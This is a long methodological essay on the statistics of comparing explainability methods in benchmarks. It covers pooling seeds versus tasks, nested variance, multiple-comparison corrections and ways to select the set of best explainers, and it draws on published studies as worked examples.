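Narrow claims can be useful. A hospital that has installed one skin-cancer model needs to know which explainer works best on that model, so it should test on many images and can ignore retrained copies. A researcher who recommends an explainer for molecules in general needs to test on many tasks, and even a million molecules from a single task would not be enough.

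### Where the variation comes from

An explainer's score on a task can change for four reasons when the experiment is repeated. A new training seed produces a different model. The explainer may itself use random sampling. A new split of the data changes what the model learns, and a new choice of test inputs changes which predictions the explainer explains.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the explainers' own sampling noise separately. The study used one random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict income from census records. Patel kept the forest fixed and ran KernelSHAP and LIME several times on its predictions for the same 120 people. Both methods estimate importances from random variations of the input. Between two runs, the importance of a person's age typically changed by 0.09% of the total importance for KernelSHAP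 and by 0.44% for LIME.

Other explainers are deterministic once the model is fixed. Saliency computes a gradient, so running it twice on the same model and input gives the same importances. If "five seeds" means five runs of the explainers on one model, Saliency's score would be identical in all five, while LIME's would vary slightly. If Saliency won every time, the one-sided p-value would be 1/32, and ten runs would bring it below 0.001. But the extra runs would only confirm that Saliency wins on that one model.

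The best-known study of these sources, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier and colleagues, 2021), examined predictive models rather than explainers. It found that the choice of training and test data usually caused more variation than the random starting weights. It recommended varying as many sources as possible in every run, instead of only the training seed.

They also proposed a criterion, the probability that A outperforms B in a new run. They call a lead significant if the confidence interval for this probability lies above 0.5, and meaningful if the interval also reaches above 0.75. Their recommended sample size is 29 runs per method, which comes from

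N = (1.645 + 1.645)² / (6 × (0.75 − 0.5)²) = 28.9

where each 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of error, one for a false positive and one for missing a true probability of 0.75. In the running example, A wins four seeds out of five, or 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for its win probability runs from 28% to 99%.

### Thirty-five pairs from seven tasks

Suppose a benchmark has seven tasks with five seeds each. A rival loses to the best explainer on five tasks and wins on two, where the differences are the smallest and third smallest of the seven. If the analyst averages over seeds and tests the seven task means, the ranks of the rival's two wins sum to 1 + 3 = 4. Seven of the 128 possible sign patterns give a sum of 4 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 7/128, or 0.055, and the rival stays in bold.

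Now suppose the analyst counts every seed as a separate pair, and the five seeds nearly repeat each task's difference. The task with the smallest difference takes ranks 1 to 5, and the task with the third smallest takes ranks 11 to 15. The rival's rank sum is 15 + 65 = 80. For 35 pairs, the expected sum is 315 and the standard deviation is 61.1, so

z = (80 − 315)/61.1 = −3.85

The one-sided p-value is about 0.00006, nearly a thousand times smaller than before. The rival method is no longer in bold, although the extra seeds added almost no information beyond the seven means.

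The pooled test goes wrong because it treats the 35 signs as independent, when this example has only seven independent signs, each repeated five times. If neither explainer has an advantage on tasks of this kind, all 128 patterns of task signs are equally likely. The pooled test rejects at the 0.05 level for 31 of them, so its actual false-positive rate is 24%.

Real seeds rarely repeat each other so closely. Let r be the correlation between two differences from the same task, and m the number of seeds per task. Pooling understates the variance of the average difference by a factor of

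1 + (m − 1)r

With five seeds and r = 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 35 pairs carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. That number ranges from 35 when r = 0 down to seven when r = 1.

The pooled test is valid for one claim, that the explainers differ on at least one of these seven tasks. Under the null hypothesis that neither explainer has an advantage on any of them, the seeds within a task are independent and all 35 signs are fair coin flips. Readers of a table that averages over tasks, as B-XAIC's does, are likely to draw a much broader conclusion.

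### Many inputs, one trained model

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven explainers on a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. The score measures how well the pixels marked as important overlap with the outline of the lesion, averaged over 19 importance thresholds. XRAI, which assigns importance to regions rather than single pixels, had the highest average at 0.184. LIME was second at 0.141, and the basic version of Integrated Gradients was last at 0.061.

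Signed-rank tests on 500 images gave a p-value of 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁷ for XRAI against LIME and 1.51 × 10⁻⁸³ for XRAI against basic Integrated Gradients. The second value is close to the lowest possible for 500 pairs in a two-sided test with the normal approximation, about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸³, so XRAI must have scored higher than basic Integrated Gradients on almost every image.

These tests give very strong evidence about one network. Aksoy trained a single ResNet-18 on a single split of the data, and a second network could shift the scores of all 500 images together, so the p-values can't show how much XRAI's lead would change with retraining. A lead on nearly every image would probably survive, but XRAI's smaller lead over LIME is less certain.

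A test on inputs also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, came second on small lesions, close behind XRAI, but sixth of seven on large ones.

| Explainer | Small lesions | Medium lesions | Large lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.106 | 0.160 | 0.254 |
| Blur IG | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad IG | 0.083 | 0.106 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.171 |

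Over all 500 images, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad IG did not differ significantly (p = 0.156), but the table shows that SmoothGrad IG was clearly better on small lesions and Grad-CAM on large ones. The sample contained 133 small and 207 large lesions. A clinic that sees mostly early, small lesions could get a significant result in favour of SmoothGrad IG. XRAI was best in all three size groups, so its first place does not depend on the mix of lesion sizes.

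Patel also tested on inputs but handled repeated runs more carefully. Patel measured how much binning ages before they reach the model changes the importance of age. Three runs of KernelSHAP and five of LIME for each of 120 people gave 360 and 600 explanations for each way of binning. Patel took the median over runs and ran the signed-rank tests on the resulting 120 values, one per person.

Nearly all the results were still significant. Patel comments that significance is easy to reach with 120 consistent pairs, and puts more weight on comparing each change with how much the explainer's results vary between reruns. For KernelSHAP, all six ways of binning changed the importance of age by more than rerunning the explainer did. For LIME, only two of the six did, and three of the others changed it by significantly less.

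Patel reused the same random draws before and after binning, so most of the sampling noise cancelled. This is why Patel could detect an effect smaller than the noise in the last result. Two explainers get the same benefit from sharing a trained model.

Patel's tests support claims about one forest and people like those 120. A second forest, trained on binned ages and tested on 60 people, gave the same ordering, with a larger change for KernelSHAP than for LIME. This is some reassurance, but two forests are too few to estimate how much forests differ.

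Thousands of developers may download one version of a language model and never train their own, so a finding about that version is useful even if it applies to no other model. Researchers can therefore reasonably treat inputs as separate observations, as long as their conclusion names the model.

### Explainers that need training

Some recent explainers are language models trained to describe another model in words, which is a broader sense of "explainer" than a method that scores pixels or atoms. These explainers have their own training seeds, which add another source of variation.

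In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to describe features, which are patterns extracted from a language model's internal activity. They compared its descriptions with GPT-5's for 300 features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A paired bootstrap over features gave the intervals in the third column below. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that strongly activate the feature. The input score measures whether such sentences activate the feature more than neutral ones do. The output score measures whether the description matches the text Llama writes when the feature is amplified.

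The bootstrap resamples features but keeps the same trained explainer. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the explainer with four seeds and scored each version on 100 features of a different model, Gemma-2-9B. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.0 points for generative accuracy, 1.7 for the input score and 1.8 for the output score. The intervals in the last column add this seed variance to the bootstrap variance, assuming the Gemma values also apply to Llama.

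| Score | Lead over GPT-5, in points | 95% interval, features only | Interval with seeds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 5.9 | 2.2 to 9.7 | 1.7 to 10.1 |
| Input score | 4.7 | 0.3 to 9.0 | −0.8 to 10.2 |
| Output score | 6.0 | 0.0 to 12.0 | −1.0 to 13.0 |

The lead in generative accuracy would survive, while the lead in input score would no longer be significant. This is only a rough check, since it borrows the seed variation from another model and four seeds measure it poorly. (The main results table also puts GPT-5's generative accuracy at 54.5, not the 52.5 used in the bootstrap, which would reduce the lead from 5.9 to 3.9.)

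The same research group brought the two sources closer together in a later project, *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained a language model to explain reward models, which score chatbot responses. Each explanation names a behaviour that supposedly raises the score, such as giving steps in order. An explanation passes the strictest test if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score.

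RewardExplainer's explanations passed this test more often than GPT-4o's for all three training seeds, by 5.6, 6.8 and 6.4 percentage points. He and colleagues bootstrapped 300 pairs of responses separately for each seed, and every interval excluded zero. The interval for the first seed ran from 1.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

The three significant results are weaker evidence than three independent replications would be, because all three tests used the same 300 pairs. If those pairs happened to suit RewardExplainer, all three results would benefit. The standard error due to the choice of pairs is about 1.9 points, while the standard deviation between seeds is 0.6, which suggests that more response pairs would narrow the uncertainty more than more training seeds would. Three seeds are too few to establish this firmly, since the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation reaches 3.7.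 The tests also cover just one reward model, although the main results show RewardExplainer ahead of GPT-4o on two others.

### Seeds that choose the inputs

A "seed" may select a new sample of inputs without training a new model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how well explanations help a language model predict a text classifier's decisions. Each of their 50 seeds only selected 40 texts, 20 as examples and 20 for the test, while the classifier for each dataset stayed the same. Their tests can therefore support conclusions about other texts given to the same classifiers, but not about retrained classifiers.

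Poché and colleagues averaged the seeds in groups of five, which left ten values per setting. Averaging makes each score less coarse, since accuracy on 100 predictions moves in steps of one percentage point instead of five. That is sensible preparation for a t-test, which assumes roughly normal differences, but it does not change the overall mean or make it more precise.

Poché and colleagues then pooled the groups to compare explanation methods in pairs, running t-tests on 600 matched differences from ten settings, ten groups of seeds and six types of prompt. The six prompt types reuse the same texts, so the 600 differences come from only 100 separate groups of texts. The ten settings come from six datasets, four of them from a single collection of biographies. Of the 21 pairs of methods, 20 differed significantly before Holm's correction and 17 after it. These results support claims about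 average performance in these ten settings, with these classifiers.

A pooled average can hide differences between datasets, as another comparison in the same study shows. It used a similar design to compare two prompt formats rather than two explanation methods. With the datasets pooled, the new format scored significantly higher for eight of ten prompt types. When Poché and colleagues separated the datasets, 33 of the 60 comparisons were significant, 26 favouring the new format and seven the old. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, four prompt types favoured the new format and three the old.

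### Contradictory winners among graph explainers

How much the choice of observation matters depends on whether the same explainers perform best on different tasks. For graph neural networks, early evidence suggests that they often don't. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, collected comparisons from 2022 and 2023 that reached contradictory conclusions.

Yuan and colleagues reported that SubgraphX, an explainer designed for graphs, beat the others "significantly and consistently". Amara and colleagues tested ten other real datasets and found that the simple gradient did best overall. Gradient-based methods also did best in a study of malware. Agarwal and colleagues found that SubgraphX was best on synthetic graphs, but gradient-based methods were best on three real datasets.

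As Chaszczewicz points out, these studies used different scores, networks and sets of explainers, so the tasks alone do not explain the contradictions. Longa and colleagues compared explainers within a single project, which makes their study more informative. The best explainer still changed between datasets, and methods that worked well for some network architectures failed for others.

Amara and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They turned their results into a decision tree that recommends an explainer for each purpose, then tried the tree on a new dataset. According to Chaszczewicz, the explainer that performed best on that dataset was one the tree did not recommend for any purpose. One new dataset is limited evidence, but it bears on the claim that practitioners care about.

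Later results are more mixed. Nishankar and colleagues found that the order of the explainers was the same across image classifiers for some metrics but not for others. XRAI's first place for every size of skin lesion is another stable result, though only within one dataset. Rankings seem to carry over for some scores and explainers, so researchers have to test whether they do in each benchmark.

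### How to analyse nested data

Inputs belong to a trained model, and trained models belong to a task. Statisticians call such data nested. A simple equation shows what each level contributes. Write the paired difference on input i, for seed s of task t, as

d(t, s, i) = δ + uₜ + vₜₛ + eₜₛᵢ

where δ is A's average lead on tasks of this kind, uₜ is the extra lead or deficit on task t, vₜₛ is the same for one trained model, and eₜₛᵢ is what remains for a single input. Call the standard deviations of these last three terms ω, η and σ. With T tasks, S seeds per task and N inputs per seed, the average of all the differences has variance

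ω²/T + η²/(TS) + σ²/(TSN)

Adding seeds shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. With seven tasks, five seeds, 1,000 inputs, and invented values of 0.05 for ω, 0.02 for η and 0.2 for σ, the standard error of the average lead is 0.0192. Doubling the number of seeds lowers it to 0.0191, while doubling the number of tasks lowers it to 0.0136. A test that treats all 35,000 differences as independent would use a standard error of about 0.0011, which is 17 times too small.

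A mixed-effects model estimates δ and the three standard deviations together. It treats the explainer as a fixed factor and the tasks and seeds as random factors, as Williams defines these terms. It can use every score, even when tasks have different numbers of seeds, and show which level contributes most to the uncertainty. Test inputs are often the same for every seed, and the model can include an extra term to account for this.

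A model fitted to raw scores instead of differences needs a random effect for how much each explainer's advantage changes from task to task, which is the role of uₜ above. An analyst can easily leave this term out by assuming that a random effect for each task accounts for the nesting. That effect only captures how hard the task is for all explainers. Without the additional term, the model treats repeated seeds of a task as independent evidence about the explainers and again produces tiny p-values.

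A simpler option is a task-level test, which averages the differences within each task and then applies a signed-rank test or a paired t-test to the task means. The Friedman test can compare many explainers at once, using tasks as blocks. If every task has the same number of seeds and inputs, the mixed-effects model normally gives the same result for δ as the t-test on task means, so its extra complexity has no benefit for that question.

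For most explainer benchmarks, the task-level test seems the better choice. Seven tasks are too few to estimate ω precisely, however elaborate the model is. An estimate of 0.05 from seven task means would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.11, even if seeds added no noise. With seven tasks, the signed-rank test can still rule out a rival that loses on almost every task.

Tasks may not be independent either. B-XAIC has more than one task about rings, and an explainer that fails on one will probably do poorly on the others. Averaging related tasks into one value is the cautious option, but it reduces an already small sample.

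### What would settle the choice

Some disagreements about the unit arise because researchers have different claims in mind, and would disappear if they stated the claim before running the test. A claim that an explainer is best on a particular network requires inputs as the separate observations, while a claim that it is best on new tasks requires tasks.

A harder objection is that researchers don't draw benchmark tasks at random. They pick them because the data exist or because the correct explanation is known, so a test that treats seven tasks as a random sample makes a false assumption. Defenders of pooling can say that they only want to describe those seven tasks, for which the seeds are the right unit. That position is consistent, but it is a reason to report a separate result for each task rather than one average with one p-value. Readers choosing an explainer for their own data still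 need to generalise, and the variation between tasks is their best guide, even if the sample is imperfect.

The remaining question is how much an explainer's lead varies between tasks compared with between seeds. Benchmark builders could answer it for their own data by publishing the paired difference for every seed on every task, which is 35 numbers for two explainers, seven tasks and five seeds. Pooling does little harm if differences from the same task are no more alike than differences from different tasks. But if the five differences within each task are nearly identical, the benchmark effectively has seven observations, one per task.

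New tasks would give a stronger test. Researchers could record which explainers are significantly worse under a pooled test and under a task-level test, then build more tasks of the same kind and rerun the comparison. If the pairs that differed significantly only in the pooled test kept the same order on most of the new tasks, those differences would be real, and the stricter task-level test would have missed them. If the order reversed about half the time, the extra significant results would have been an artefact of counting seeds as tasks.

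## Choosing the winner and testing against it with the same scores

The direction of a one-sided test should be fixed before anyone sees the scores, but a bolding rule uses the scores to choose it. The benchmark first picks the explainer with the highest mean, then tests whether its rivals score lower on the same seeds. The winner often came first partly because those seeds happened to favour it, so the scores used in the test are biased against its rivals.

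Suppose two explainers, A and B, are equally good and the benchmark has five seeds. If the researchers name A beforehand, the signed-rank test excludes B only if A wins every seed, which has probability 1/32, or 3.1%. But if they wait to see which explainer is ahead, they also exclude A if B wins every seed, so the chance of wrongly excluding one of the two is 2/32, or 6.25%. Doubling the one-sided p-value corrects for this by making the test two-sided, but five seeds are then too few to exclude either explainer.

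### False winners and false exclusions among nine explainers

Suppose nine explainers are equally good and their scores are independent. An explainer is the only one in bold after five seeds only if it beats the other eight on every seed. Each explainer has a (1/9)⁵ probability of doing this, so the chance that one of the nine does is 9 × (1/9)⁵ = 9⁻⁴, or about 1 in 6,600.

Wrongly excluding an equally good rival is far more likely. If the scores are normally distributed, the winner beats at least one of its eight rivals on all five seeds in roughly 57% of such benchmarks. A given rival loses to the winner on every seed about 13% of the time, rather than 3.1%, because the winner is whichever of the nine methods had the luckiest scores.

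A false sole winner is this rare only because all nine explainers are tied. If two are tied for first and the other seven are far behind, the chance that one of the two is the only explainer in bold is again 6.25%.

The error rate therefore depends on what the bold type is supposed to mean. Testing whether one particular explainer is the best requires a different procedure from identifying which explainers could be the best.

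### Is this explainer the best?

To claim that A is the best of nine, a researcher has to show that it beats all eight rivals. The standard procedure is the intersection-union test, which Saikali and Berger trace to Gleser (1973) and Berger (1982) in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem* (1998). The null hypothesis is that at least one rival is as good as A. The researcher runs eight one-sided tests at the 0.05 level and rejects the null hypothesis only if all eight are significant.

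If the researcher named A in advance, no further correction is necessary. Suppose B is as good as A, so the null hypothesis is true. The researcher would falsely claim that A is best only if all eight tests rejected, including the test against B, which rejects at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other seven to reject as well can only lower that rate. This holds even when the tests are correlated, as they are here because all eight use A's scores.

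The drawback is low power. If A leads every rival by two standard deviations of the paired differences, it beats a given rival on all five seeds with probability 0.89. If the eight tests were independent, it would beat all eight rivals on every seed with probability 0.40. The true probability is somewhat higher because the tests share A's scores. With a lead of one standard deviation, the probability of beating all eight, again assuming independence, is about 0.001.

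Saikali and Berger describe a more powerful version for two independent comparisons. At the 0.05 level, it also rejects when both p-values fall between 0.05 and 0.10, or when both fall in the same later band of that width, up to 0.5. The error rate stays at 5%, but p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 would establish superiority while 0.04 and 0.06 would not. Few readers would accept that. The method also does not apply to explainers compared with the same A, because those comparisons are not independent.

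If the candidate is chosen from the same scores used to test it, six seeds are enough to claim a sole winner under a simple rule that one explainer must come first on every seed. An explainer that is not better than all the others has at most an even chance of coming first on any seed, and the chances for all explainers add up to 1. The probability of a false claim is therefore at most 2/64, or 3.1%, however many explainers are compared.

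*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena et al., 2026) compares three ways of getting a language model to describe features, the patterns that a vision model detects internally. Top-k shows the language model the images that activate a feature most, Steering amplifies the feature while the model processes a blank image, and a hybrid method does both. The paper's tables underline a score only if it is significantly higher than both of the others by one-sided rank-sum tests at the 0.05 level. For Gemma 3, they underline the hybrid's score of 0.193 for how well descriptions match images, against 0.190 for Top-k and 0.186 for Steering.

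Requiring a method to beat both others removes the need to correct for testing it against two rivals. However, any of the three can earn the underline, so if two are tied for first, the chance of a false underline can approach 10%. Ferrando and colleagues also repeat the tests for several metrics and mention no correction. The hybrid method leads in most columns, so its overall advantage is probably not due to chance. But the claim that it is best on every metric is too strong, because in a later layer of Gemma 3, Steering alone has the highest score for overlap with the relevant image regions, 0.204 against 0.196 for the hybrid.

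### Bonferroni and Holm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. The Bonferroni procedure keeps this probability at or below α by running each of m tests at level α/m. The family-wise error rate cannot exceed the sum of the tests' individual error rates, which is at most m × α/m = α. This holds whether or not the tests are independent.

With nine explainers and a winner named in advance, there are eight comparisons, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/8 = 0.00625. An exact signed-rank test needs eight pairs of scores to reach this threshold, since its smallest p-value is 1/128 = 0.0078 with seven pairs and 1/256 = 0.0039 with eight. Testing all 36 pairs of explainers one-sided requires ten seeds, one fewer than two-sided testing. The researcher must also have predicted the better explainer in every pair. With five seeds, correcting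 for just two comparisons keeps every explainer in bold.

Sture Holm's procedure of 1979 gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as often:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, up to α for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Reject the hypotheses before it and keep the rest.

To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Just before the procedure first rejects one of them, at least m₀ hypotheses have not been rejected, so the threshold is at most α/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value of α/m₀ or less, which has probability at most α.

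In this invented example, a researcher names method A in advance and compares it with eight rivals on eight seeds. W− is the sum of the ranks for the seeds on which A loses.

| Rival | W− | p | Holm threshold | Rules that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0063 | uncorrected, Holm, Bonferroni |
| C | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0071 | uncorrected, Holm, Bonferroni |
| D | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0083 | uncorrected, Holm |
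| E | 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0100 | uncorrected |
| F | 4 | 0.0273 | 0.0125 | uncorrected |
| G | 5 | 0.0391 | 0.0167 | uncorrected |
| H | 8 | 0.0977 | 0.0250 | none |
| I | 12 | 0.2305 | 0.0500 | none |

Without correction, the table would show three explainers (A, H and I) in bold. Holm's procedure leaves six in bold and Bonferroni leaves seven. A correction usually makes it harder to claim success, but here it makes it easier to share first place. A researcher whose new explainer trails slightly behind the best one would therefore benefit from the strictest correction.

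Correction matters much less in large samples. With 500 images, Aksoy applied Holm's procedure to all 21 pairs of seven explainers, so the strictest threshold was 0.0024. Every p-value in the comparisons Aksoy lists is either below 10⁻¹⁶ or above 0.07, so the correction doesn't change which of them are significant.

### What a set of possible winners should guarantee

A bolded set makes more sense as a list of the explainers that could be the best. Like a confidence interval, it should contain the true best explainer with a stated probability, such as 95%. A long list means that the data cannot narrow down the candidates.

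This guarantee is ambiguous if several explainers are tied for best. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, distinguish three versions. Weak coverage means the set contains at least one of the best with 95% probability. Pointwise coverage means each of the best has at least a 95% chance of being in the set. Uniform coverage means the set contains all of them with 95% probability.

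When nine equally good explainers are compared over five seeds, with the same independent normal scores as before, the ordinary bolding rule has 100% weak coverage, because the winner is always in the set and is one of the best. Its pointwise coverage is about 88%, and its uniform coverage is only about 43%.

Bonferroni's correction for eight comparisons restores pointwise coverage, even though the same scores choose the winner. The bolded set can miss a truly best explainer only if one of its eight rivals beats it with a p-value of 0.00625 or less. Each rival does so with probability at most 0.00625, so the probability that any of them does is at most 5%. Holm's looser thresholds don't have this guarantee here, because his proof relies on a fixed list of hypotheses. For uniform coverage, Bonferroni's correction has to allow for 72 possible errors, because any of the nine explainers could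 be the winner and wrongly exclude any of the other eight.

Pointwise coverage seems sufficient for a benchmark table. Someone proposing an explainer wants assurance that it won't be left out by chance if it is one of the best, and someone choosing an explainer needs only one good candidate. Uniform coverage would matter if researchers planned to discard every explainer outside the set.

### Gupta's subset selection and Hsu's intervals

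Shanti Gupta worked on this problem in the 1950s and published a widely used solution for normally distributed data in 1965. His rule keeps every explainer whose mean is close enough to the highest one:

keep explainer i if x̄ᵢ ≥ x̄max − D, where D = d × s × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of seeds and s is the estimated standard deviation of the noise in a single score. The multiplier d keeps the chance of dropping a truly best explainer to at most 5%, even in the worst case, when all the explainers are tied. It corrects for comparisons with all the rivals at once, and it is less strict than Bonferroni because it accounts for the scores those comparisons share.

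Gupta's original method assumes separate samples for each explainer. When explainers share trained models, the analyst first removes each model's average effect. With nine explainers and five shared models, d is about 2.5. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.023, as in the example with five seeds, then s√2 is also 0.023 and D = 2.5 × 0.023/√5 ≈ 0.026. The gap between A and B in that example is 0.026 too, so B would be right at the cutoff.

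Five seeds are enough for this rule to exclude an explainer because it assumes that the noise is normal and equally large for every explainer, so all 45 scores help to estimate s. Equal noise is doubtful because an explainer that scores close to 1 on every model has little room to vary, while one that draws random samples has an extra source of variation. If the noise differs, D will be too small for the noisiest explainers and too large for the steadiest.

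Jason Hsu's multiple comparisons with the best (1984) turns the same cutoff into an interval for how far each explainer is ahead of or behind the best of the others. Let gᵢ be explainer i's mean minus the highest mean among the others. The interval runs

from min(0, gᵢ − D) to max(0, gᵢ + D)

and all the intervals are correct together with probability of at least 95%. Suppose A, B and C have means of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.85, and D is 0.026.

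| Explainer | Mean minus best of the others | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.01 | −0.016 to 0.036 |
| B | −0.01 | −0.036 to 0.016 |
| C | −0.05 | −0.076 to 0 |

C's interval ends at 0, so C is not better than both of the others, and it may be as much as 0.076 behind. Either A or B could be the best. If A's interval had started at 0, which requires a lead of at least D, the analyst could have called A the best without naming it in advance. Hsu's method therefore answers both questions and shows the size of the gaps, so it is more useful to readers than bold type.

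### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, developed a method for comparing economic forecasts that does not assume normal data. It removes the weakest candidates one at a time:

1. Start with all the explainers.
2. Test whether everything still in the set is equally good.
3. If the test rejects, remove the explainer that is furthest below the set's average, measured in standard errors, and return to step 2.
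4. If the test does not reject, stop. The explainers that remain are the model confidence set.

Every test uses the 5% level, but the errors don't build up over the sequence. While the set still contains worse explainers, step 3 is very likely to remove one of them if the sample is large. Once only the best remain, the next test has a 5% chance of a false rejection. If it doesn't reject, the procedure stops. The method therefore has uniform coverage in large samples.

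Each explainer also gets a p-value, which is the largest p-value from any test up to and including the one that would remove it. In an illustration by Hansen and colleagues, successive tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.04. At the 5% level, the procedure removes four candidates and stops at the fifth. The sixth candidate's p-value is 0.07, even though its own test gave 0.04, because the procedure stops before reaching that test.

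Hansen and colleagues estimate the null distribution with a bootstrap, and their guarantees are for large samples. In one simulation, nine of ten models were worse than the best by a fifth of a standard deviation, and removing all nine took about 800 observations. The remaining set almost always included the best model. In a variant with several models tied for best, it included all of them close to the intended 90% of the time, except in very short samples. Five seeds are too few for these results to be reassuring, and a bootstrap from five values understates the uncertainty.

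A version of the procedure for few seeds could shuffle the explainers' labels within each seed instead of using the bootstrap. Nine explainers can be ordered in 362,880 ways on each seed, so the p-values could be very small even with five seeds. Hansen and colleagues prove that the procedure works in samples of any size if each test has at most a 5% chance of both rejecting and removing one of the best. Shuffling guarantees this when all the explainers in the set are equally good, but someone would still have to prove it for sets that contain worse ones. Once only two explainers remain, the test cannot separate them at the 5% level with five seeds.

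### Confidence sets for ranks

An explainer is the best if its true rank is 1, so a confidence set for ranks also identifies the possible winners. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm published a method for constructing such sets in 2024 and applied it to rankings of neighbourhoods and countries. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe the steps and provide software in *csranks*.

To find the possible ranks of explainer E among nine, the analyst computes intervals for the difference between E and each of the other eight, wide enough that all eight intervals are correct together with 95% probability. If two explainers are clearly better than E and three are clearly worse, E's rank is between 3 and 6. Doing this for all nine explainers at once requires wider intervals, because they must cover all 36 differences. Any explainer whose possible ranks include 1 could be the best. The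 same calculation also identifies the explainers that might be in the top three, which bold type cannot show.

The method sets the width of the intervals by simulating normal errors with the estimated variances and correlations of the explainers' means. It allows for unequal noise and correlated scores, but it needs enough observations to estimate them. Five seeds are too few for nine explainers, because a 9 × 9 covariance matrix estimated from five observations has rank at most 4, and the theory assumes full rank.

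A version for counts is valid in samples of any size. It was first used for opinion polls, where each respondent chooses one party. In a benchmark, each seed could count as one vote for the explainer with the highest score. To compare A with B, the analyst keeps only the seeds on which one of them came first and tests whether A's share of those is significantly above one half. Holm's procedure then corrects for the number of comparisons. If A comes first on every seed, the p-value against each rival is 1/2ⁿ, the same minimum as for the signed-rank test. This version ranks explainers by how often they come first, so one that is always a close second would rank near the bottom.

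*Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) offers another way to avoid large-sample theory. It starts from a model of how random noise produces the observed scores, then keeps every ranking compatible with plausible values of that noise. Its coverage guarantee holds for small samples, but only if the noise model is right, and five seeds are hardly enough to confirm that.

### Choosing the rival on separate seeds

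Kim and Ramdas avoid correcting for the number of rivals by using different data to choose the rival and to run the test. For each explainer, their method takes these steps:

1. Split the observations into two halves.
2. On one half, find the explainer's strongest rival, which is either the one with the best mean or the one with the largest lead relative to its noise.
3. On the other half, run a single one-sided test of whether that rival is better.
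4. Keep the explainer in the set unless the test rejects.

A truly best explainer has no better rival, so the test in step 3 wrongly rejects it only about 5% of the time, whichever rival step 2 picks. This gives pointwise coverage for any number of explainers. Kim and Ramdas use a normal approximation in step 3, so their own guarantee is for large samples.

The idea also works with an exact signed-rank test, which makes it suitable for benchmarks with few seeds. With eight seeds, a researcher could use three to choose the rival and five to run the test. Suppose an explainer is one standard deviation worse than the best. If the first three seeds pick out the best as its rival, the test excludes the worse explainer with probability 0.42. With Bonferroni's correction on all eight seeds, excluding it requires the best explainer to win on every seed, which has probability 0.25. However, the result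 of the split test depends on which seeds go into which group, so the researcher must fix the split before seeing any scores.

An earlier method by Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024) compares each candidate with a weighted average of its rivals, giving the most weight to the strongest. In simulations by Kim and Ramdas, it excluded the best candidate too often in some settings and had little power in others. Kim and Ramdas were comparing it with their own method, but *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also notes that one of the earlier method's assumptions can fail when the candidates' scores are highly correlated. Several explainers in a typical benchmark are variants of the same gradient method, so the assumption could easily fail there.

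In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), Zrnic and Fithian keep every candidate that scores within a certain distance of the observed winner, as Gupta's rule does. Their distance adapts to the data, so candidates that are far behind add less to the correction. A benchmark with three strong explainers and six very weak ones would need a smaller correction for having nine.

### Which methods work with few seeds

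The table gives the smallest number of seeds with which each method could exclude one of nine explainers at the 5% level.

| Method | Main assumption | Fewest seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank tests with Bonferroni | symmetric differences if two explainers are equally good | 8 |
| Separate seeds for choosing the rival, then a signed-rank test | the same, with the split fixed in advance | 6 |
| Gupta's rule or Hsu's intervals | normal noise of equal size | 2 |
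| Model confidence set with bootstrap | a large sample | no reliable minimum |
| Confidence sets for ranks from estimated covariances | a large sample | no reliable minimum |

With five seeds, only Gupta's and Hsu's methods can exclude any explainer from the set of possible winners with a stated guarantee, and that guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise. Hsu's intervals seem the best choice if the explainers' scores vary by similar amounts from seed to seed. If they clearly don't, the researchers can publish the paired differences without excluding any explainer. With about eight or more seeds, choosing the rival on separate seeds requires much weaker assumptions and is easy to explain.

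### The winner's score is too high

Selection also affects the winner's reported score. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that the option with the best observed average may be truly better or may have been lucky in that sample, so its average tends to overstate its future performance. Economists call this the winner's curse.

For nine equally good explainers with independent normal noise, the highest mean is on average 1.49 standard errors above the true value. If each explainer's own noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per seed, the standard error over five seeds is 0.009, and the winner's score is too high by about 0.013 on average. Noise alone also gives it an average lead of about 0.005 over the runner-up. Noise that shifts all the explainers' scores together, such as the effect of an easy model, does not add to this lead.

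The bias shrinks when one explainer is far ahead, since it would have won without luck, so no single correction suits every benchmark. *Valuing Winners* reports that methods designed for small differences do poorly when there are none, and vice versa. The bias also depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. The winner may not be the truly best explainer, so its score overstates its own true mean by at least as much as it overstates the best explainer's true mean.

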